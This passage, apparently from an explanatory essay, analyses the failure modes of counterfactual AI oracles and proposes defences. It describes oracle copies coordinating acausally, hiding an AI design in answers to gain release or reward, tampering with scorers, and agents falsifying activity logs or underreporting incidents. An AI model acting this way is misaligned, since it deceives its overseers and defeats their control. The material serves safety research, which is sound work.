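Operators can test directly whether erasures are predictable. They give a classifier, or the oracle itself, each question along with everything the oracle could see, and ask whether the draw erased the answer. With 500 erased episodes and 9,500 read ones, chance alone would move the AUROC by only about 0.013 from 0.5 in a typical test, so a result of 0.55 would be strong evidence of a leak. But this test can miss rare exemptions. If operators never erased the 1% of questions that were most urgent, a classifier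 that spotted every one would still score only about 0.505. Operators need to check the procedure itself for exemptions, as well as its results. (These figures are simple statistics and do not come from the sources.)

A different test can show whether the oracle is less careful when people read its answers. Operators compare its accuracy in erased and read episodes, using only questions whose outcomes nobody can influence, such as the height of a tide or the contents of a sealed record. On most other questions, readers' reactions would change the outcome and make the comparison unreliable. A machine scores the answers in both kinds of episode, and the scores from read episodes are not used in training. If the oracle is clearly less accurate when people read its answers, it must be distinguishing between the episodes. Even if its accuracy is the same, it might still be treating important questions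 differently from harmless ones.

To test for longer-range goals, developers could run a simulation in which a slightly worse forecast now makes later questions much easier. An oracle with an episodic goal would refuse the trade. An oracle with a longer-range goal might accept it, but it might also refuse because it recognised the simulation. Good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence if the simulation were obviously artificial to the oracle. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results together with how easily models can recognise the test.

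Developers can't use behaviour to tell apart two goals that lead to the same answers in every situation they can create. Dai suggested that distinguishing them might require examining how a model works inside. Researchers have started to do this, and Li and colleagues cite experiments that changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering an internal signal of being tested. Developers could suppress that signal in an oracle and see whether its forecasts change, but they would need access to the model's internals and would first have to find the signal.

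Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Developers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The test could refute the claim by finding many, but it could not prove the claim. Even if 300 training runs produced no dangerous predictor, the true rate could be as high as 1%, and few developers could afford to train a large model 300 times.

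## Can the answer or its scoring be corrupted even when nobody reads it?

Suppose training has worked, so that an oracle's only goal is a high score in the current episode and it can't predict the draw. It can still give a misleading or even dangerous answer if other oracles' answers reach readers when its own is erased, or if the scorer records something other than the true outcome.

### Two oracles and one company

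A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the stock market. Each group uses its own random draw to decide whether to erase a forecast. When one group erases its forecast, the other groups' forecasts still reach traders, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. Dai vaguely agreed with the concern and asked for a specific example.

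The experiment with fictional companies can supply one. (The figures here extend it and do not come from the literature.) A company makes 6 if nobody reads a prediction, and 4.2 plus 60% of the prediction if people do. Oracles A and B both forecast its profit, each with its own 5% erasure rate. Investors react to two matching predictions as they would to one. When the draw erases A's answer, people still read B's answer 95% of the time, so A's best answer is

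a = 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (4.2 + 0.6b)

where b is B's answer. If B says 6, A does best with 7.71. B then does best with 8.68, and A with 9.24. The two answers settle at 9.98, or 1.66 times the baseline profit.

| Arrangement | Prediction for a company with a baseline profit of 6 |
|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle | 6 |
| Two oracles that share a draw | 6 |
| Two oracles with separate draws, 50% erasure rate | 7.29 |
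| Two oracles with separate draws, 20% erasure rate | 8.77 |
| Two oracles with separate draws, 5% erasure rate | 9.98 |
| Three oracles with separate draws, 5% erasure rate | 10.47 |
| One oracle that is scored when people read its answer | 10.5 |

With three oracles, the protection has almost disappeared. Using one shared draw for all the oracles restores it completely, because whenever a machine scores one answer, nobody has read any of the others. Each oracle's answers are erased no more often than before, but all the answers are now erased at once.

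This company has only one self-consistent forecast, so the oracles can only move toward that. Other questions have several self-consistent answers, and according to Heitzig, the danger is that an oracle is free to choose among them. When two episodic oracles have separate draws, neither they nor anyone else deliberately chooses one. The result depends on where their answers start and how they adjust to each other.

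One organisation can easily share a draw, but rivals would find it hard because they would have to agree on a random source and on which questions count as the same. Rubi and Johannes think a reliable solution needs a hypothetical world in which oracles do not and cannot exist, and they know of no way to train for that. Such a world might also be too unlike ours. They suggest that people there might still produce useful AI safety research, but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Defining an oracle is also hard, since ordinary trading programs and human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions too.

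They also suggest replacing the oracle, in the hypothetical world, with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle would predict what happens after people read those probabilities. In the company example, if the simple forecast were always 6, the real oracle would answer 7.8. Forecasts would no longer depend on each other in a loop, but somebody would have to choose the simple forecast, and the oracle must have no influence over that choice.

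### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose staff put a question to oracle B after oracle A's answer to it is erased. A's best answer is then E(F | E₁), the expected outcome if nobody reads A's answer. The staff wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. An organisation with only one oracle can create the same problem by repeating a question, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again after an erasure.

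One forum participant doubted that breaking the rule once does any harm. In their example, a person will succeed at something unless an oracle predicts failure. Oracles A and B both correctly predict success. B does so because the person succeeds when nobody reads anything, and A does so because the person succeeds whether or not they read B's answer.

The argument works for that example because reading "success" doesn't change the outcome, but it fails for the company. If staff ask B once after every erasure of A, B answers 6, but A scores best by answering 7.71, because people usually read B's answer and raise the profit to 7.8. In the 95% of cases where people read A's 7.71, the profit rises to 8.83. A's forecast is therefore wrong both when nobody reads a forecast and when people read A's. If staff keep asking new oracles until they get an answer, people always get a forecast, and the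 only stable prediction is 10.5.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will also be ignored, so that repeated questions would do no harm. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a world where all n answers had been erased, which has probability εⁿ if ε is the erasure rate. With five questions and a 5% rate, that is about 1 in 3 million. He added that so many erasures would probably make the person asking very frustrated, and the oracle would have to predict the resulting behaviour. He preferred to lower the erasure rate. Asking twice at 5% leaves staff without an answer 0.25% of the time. Asking once at a rate of 0.25% would achieve the same, though the oracle would have far fewer examples to learn from.

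Using one draw for a whole group of questions makes the chance that all five answers are erased ε, instead of the tiny probability that separate draws would give. But the group has to cover a subject, not just one wording of a question. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to everything, and therefore to rephrase a question or split it into parts after an erasure. If people can't read a forecast of the company's profit but can read one of its dividend, they can probably infer the profit forecast and act on it.

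### Copies that reason alike

Oracles might coordinate without communicating. Most decision theories that engineers have in mind are causal, meaning an agent considers only what its choice will cause. But an agent might also consider what its choice implies about agents that reason the same way. If it has many copies, it can conclude that they will all decide as it does. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal reasoning because no signal passes between the copies.

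Another comment on *Oracle paper* applies this to an oracle's release. If an oracle gives a message designed to free AI systems, it should think it more likely that earlier oracles did the same. One of them may already be free and about to release the others. Giving the message therefore raises the oracle's estimate of its own chance of release before the operators switch it off, even though it doesn't change the past. An episodic goal doesn't rule this out, because the expected benefit arrives within the episode.

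The same reasoning could affect ordinary forecasts. Suppose an oracle can give a slightly worse answer that makes the world easier to predict. This lowers its score by 0.02, but similar answers from its copies would raise that score by 0.1. If the oracle treats its copies' choices as following from its own, it expects to gain 0.08 by giving the worse answer. Rubi and Johannes think this is especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before the outcome of the current one is known.

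Armstrong described a more dangerous version, in which each of two counterfactual oracles hides in its answer the design of an AI that will reward the other oracle. The table uses invented scores to show this from the perspective of one oracle, A. It includes only the episodes in which the draw erases A's answer, because A gets no reward in the rest.

| What happens to B's answer | Chance at a 5% erasure rate | A's score if both are honest | A's score if both hide the design |
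|---|---|---|---|
| People read it | 95% | 0.7 | 1 |
| The draw erases it | 5% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.95 |

People read B's message and build the AI, which takes control of whatever A had to predict and makes A's answer correct. A's message does the same for B. With a shared draw, only the second row can occur, so hiding the AI's design in a message doesn't raise either score.

Armstrong assumed that operators can't control every oracle in the world. He also showed that building one's own oracle, A, to reason causally isn't enough. If another oracle, B, is committed to hiding the design and A can work that out, A gets the best score by matching B. His remedy is an oracle that reasons in two steps. It first works out what everyone else, including its copies, would do if it were certain to give a default answer, such as a blank. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and picks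 its own best answer. B gains nothing by helping an oracle that will leave a blank, so B answers honestly, and A's best answer is then honest too.

Armstrong himself lists weaknesses in the remedy. B could pretend that it will hide the design whatever A does, so A must be able to recognise a bluff. An agent that reasons in these two steps would also prefer to turn itself into one that can make deals, so designers would have to prevent that change. The agent must also know which oracle it is. A commenter asked how anyone could tell a trained network which one it is, since a distant superintelligence might be running copies of the network on identical inputs. Armstrong suggested giving such worlds a probability of zero. The commenter replied that developers can't set a trained network's background beliefs by adding an instruction to the question.

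Another commenter argued that oracles don't need to coordinate deliberately. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without its own answer. Both lists of numbers could encode the same hostile AI. If people build the AI from the share prices, it controls the harvest so that the yields match the code. If they build it from the yields, it controls the share prices in the same way. Each forecast is therefore accurate given the other. The pair is self-consistent, as in the company example, but it leads to catastrophe instead of an inflated profit, and no rule about how oracles reason would exclude it. The commenter suggested that each oracle should simulate a world in which every similar program produces a blank.

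This risk depends on capabilities that no one has demonstrated in an oracle. The oracles would have to model each other closely, design an AI that can take over, conceal it in an answer and persuade somebody to build it before the episode ends. Armstrong noted that oracles capable of such reasoning wouldn't automatically use it this way. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoning by default, but warn that a clever acausal system would look the same on training questions. Keeping answers short is a more reliable protection than hoping that oracles won't reason this way. A whole number from 0 to 1,023 carries 10 bits, which is far too little for the design of an AI, while a predicted research paper has more than enough room for one.

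### Tampering with the scorer

The incentive proof in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer. If it can, an oracle that maximises its recorded reward could corrupt the scorer in an erased episode, even if there is no fault in its goal.

An answer could corrupt the scorer only by exploiting a flaw in the software that stores and compares it. Dai had claimed that supervised training prevents this, but an objection from Turner led him to doubt it. Turner compared the proposed safeguard with confining an AI, because in both cases people run a system that is looking for ways to hurt them and rely on a barrier to stop it. In the same discussion, Dai hoped that a simple comparison of stored values would be harder to attack. That is reasonable when the answer is a short number and the program rejects anything in the wrong format. It is less reasonable for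 long text, because a program needs to be much more complex to judge whether two reviews say the same thing.

If an erased answer contains an attack on the scorer instead of a forecast, nobody will notice, because nobody reads it. Inspectors could open erased answers once the scores are final, when an episodic oracle has nothing left to gain. But they would then be reading text from a possibly hostile system, as people do in every episode where the answer is read.

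Current AI systems sometimes tamper with records. In the incident Lu and Bengio describe, some AI agents made an activity log show commands they hadn't run. Those agents had tools and network access, which an oracle lacks, so the incident is better evidence about motives than about whether a confined system could succeed.

### When somebody else controls the outcome

A scorer can work perfectly and still read false data. Dai's list of unsolved problems includes "Reward Takeover on Real Earth", in which the oracle predicts that a hostile agent, such as a misaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will control the scoring data by the time the scorer reads it. The oracle therefore gives whatever answer that agent will reward. It correctly forecasts the recorded value without tampering with anything.

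A small chance that the scoring data will be corrupted can noticeably distort a numerical answer. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6, but there is a 2% chance that somebody will falsify the accounts to show 100. If the oracle is scored by squared error, its best answer is 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 100 = 7.88.

Text can be much more vulnerable. Suppose the oracle has to predict a message that staff will write next week, and scores a point only for an exact match. The staff could word an honest message in thousands of ways, so perhaps no single version has more than a 0.1% chance. If a hostile AI takes over in 2% of cases and always writes the same message, that message is by far the best answer. (Both examples are invented.) One proposed remedy is to have the oracle estimate the probability of every message and show people one drawn at random according to those probabilities. They would see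 the hostile message 2% of the time instead of every time, which would roughly double the risk they already faced from a takeover.

cousin_it's warning about chains of messages describes how the danger could spread backward in time. Suppose a hostile AI would take over in week 10 if people had no oracle to consult. An oracle that answers in week 9 and gets its score in week 11 would be scored by that AI, which could reward a message that leads readers to build it at once. An oracle that answers in week 8 and gets its score in week 10 now also faces a takeover before it is scored. The same reasoning continues back to the first week.

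Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to be unusually generous to reward the oracle. In the world where it controls the score, nobody has read the message, so it gains nothing by giving the reward. It would be making a sacrifice to help an AI in a world where the draw went the other way and the message was read. Armstrong added that a chain can only hasten the arrival of a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway. He still called the problem hard and proposed several partial defences, such as forecasting only a few minutes ahead, agreeing on a date that no forecast may cross, and cancelling an oracle's reward if a takeover seems imminent.

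cousin_it at first concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all, which Dai thought too categorical. In the same exchange, cousin_it accepted that chains would break if people stopped consulting oracles after each erasure until the scorer had finished. The price depends on how far ahead the oracles look. At one question a day and an erasure rate of 1%, an erasure comes after 100 days of use on average. Forecasts that take a week to score would then leave people without an oracle about 7% of the time, and forecasts that take 90 days would do so about 47% of the time. (This arithmetic is not from the discussion.)

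### An oracle that suspects it is in a simulation

One objection is that, even if nobody on Earth interferes, an oracle might give weight to the possibility that it is running inside a simulation whose operators will alter the data used to score it. Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that simulators who want people elsewhere to act in certain ways can change their simulation to influence the predictions those people rely on. The title refers to an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some short programs may describe a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

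David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells the story without that method. Humanity asks an honest oracle whether its president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with aliens or of conceding territory to them. The oracle reasons that a civilisation could easily simulate this moment millions of times, so it is probably in a simulation. It guesses that the simulators favour the aliens and will show it a satisfied president only if people concede. It therefore predicts that conceding will turn out better.

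Suppose the real chance of approval is 80% after a war and 30% after a concession, but in a simulation it is 0% after a war and 100% after a concession. An oracle that is 90% confident that it is in a simulation would report an 8% chance of approval after a war and a 93% chance after a concession.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for a probability at all. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while one in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little, so people should weight each case by how much depends on it. If the real case matters 1,000 times as much, the figures become 79% and 31%, close to the real ones. But an ordinary scorer can't apply these weights, because it compares an answer only with the outcome it records.

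Researchers disagree about whether even the idealised method has this flaw. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) now finds the argument partly persuasive. He used to reject it, reasoning that if a sound predictor takes simulators seriously, people should too. The idealised method doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it needs extra information to explain why its data come from a decision maker's sensors and not from the middle of a star. The hypothesis that the data come from simulators who care only about decision makers explains this with little extra information.

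Wyeth also lists the conditions the argument depends on. The simulators' universe must follow simple laws and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power to spare. The predictor must be able to work out what they want. The longer nobody interferes, the less weight the hypothesis deserves, though the weight falls slowly. Wyeth guesses that the idealised method probably isn't malign "in practice", and Matolcsi doubts that the argument will have any practical importance for some time.

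A sceptic in the comments on Wyeth's post defended a version of the method that considers only programs of limited length and running time. Its total excess error, measured in bits, can't exceed the length of the shortest program that predicts well. Another participant replied that this limits the total error but not when it occurs, so a hypothesis with goals could predict correctly for years and fail when it matters. The objection is sound, because giving 1% to an event that deserved 99% adds about 6.6 bits of excess error, so a limit of 1,000 bits would permit about 150 such failures. Erased episodes that end normally are evidence against simulators who interfere often, but little evidence against any who wait for one decisive question.

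### Which of these a shutdown review would meet

Overseers are most likely to run into the problem of several oracles, because consulting a model more than once is so easy. Suppose they have already decided on a shutdown and want to know how long customers will be without service. The interruption lasts 40 hours if nobody reads a forecast, and each hour in the forecast leads staff to do enough preparation to save half an hour. The engineering and legal teams each ask their own copy of the same model, with separate draws and an erasure rate of 5%. Each copy is scored mostly on shutdowns for which staff prepared after reading the other copy's answer. (The example is invented.)

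| | Forecast | Actual interruption after staff read it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 27 hours | 26 hours |
| One draw for both copies | 40 hours | 20 hours |

With separate draws, the forecast looks accurate, but staff prepare less and customers wait six hours longer. The overseers can avoid this by making one draw per decision and applying it to every copy, rewording and related question until the scorer has finished. They would then have no advice from any copy in 1 decision out of 20.

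False scoring data are also a practical concern and don't require a future takeover. If overseers leave an AI system on after an erasure, it may maintain the records the scorer uses. Suppose the system causes 12 incidents in three months but logs only 2. Even an honest oracle, separate from that system, scores best by forecasting 2 if it foresees the underreporting. Overseers who read that forecast will then think the system is safer than it is. The scorer would need incident records that the system under review can't edit, such as customers' own reports.

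Tampering by the oracle itself is less of a worry when the overseers ask for numbers than when they ask for the predicted text of a review. Long text also gives copies of a model more room to coordinate. The simulation argument is about pivotal decisions, and shutting down a very powerful AI could be one. But overseers have a more urgent problem to fix if they have given each team its own draw or let the system write its own incident log.
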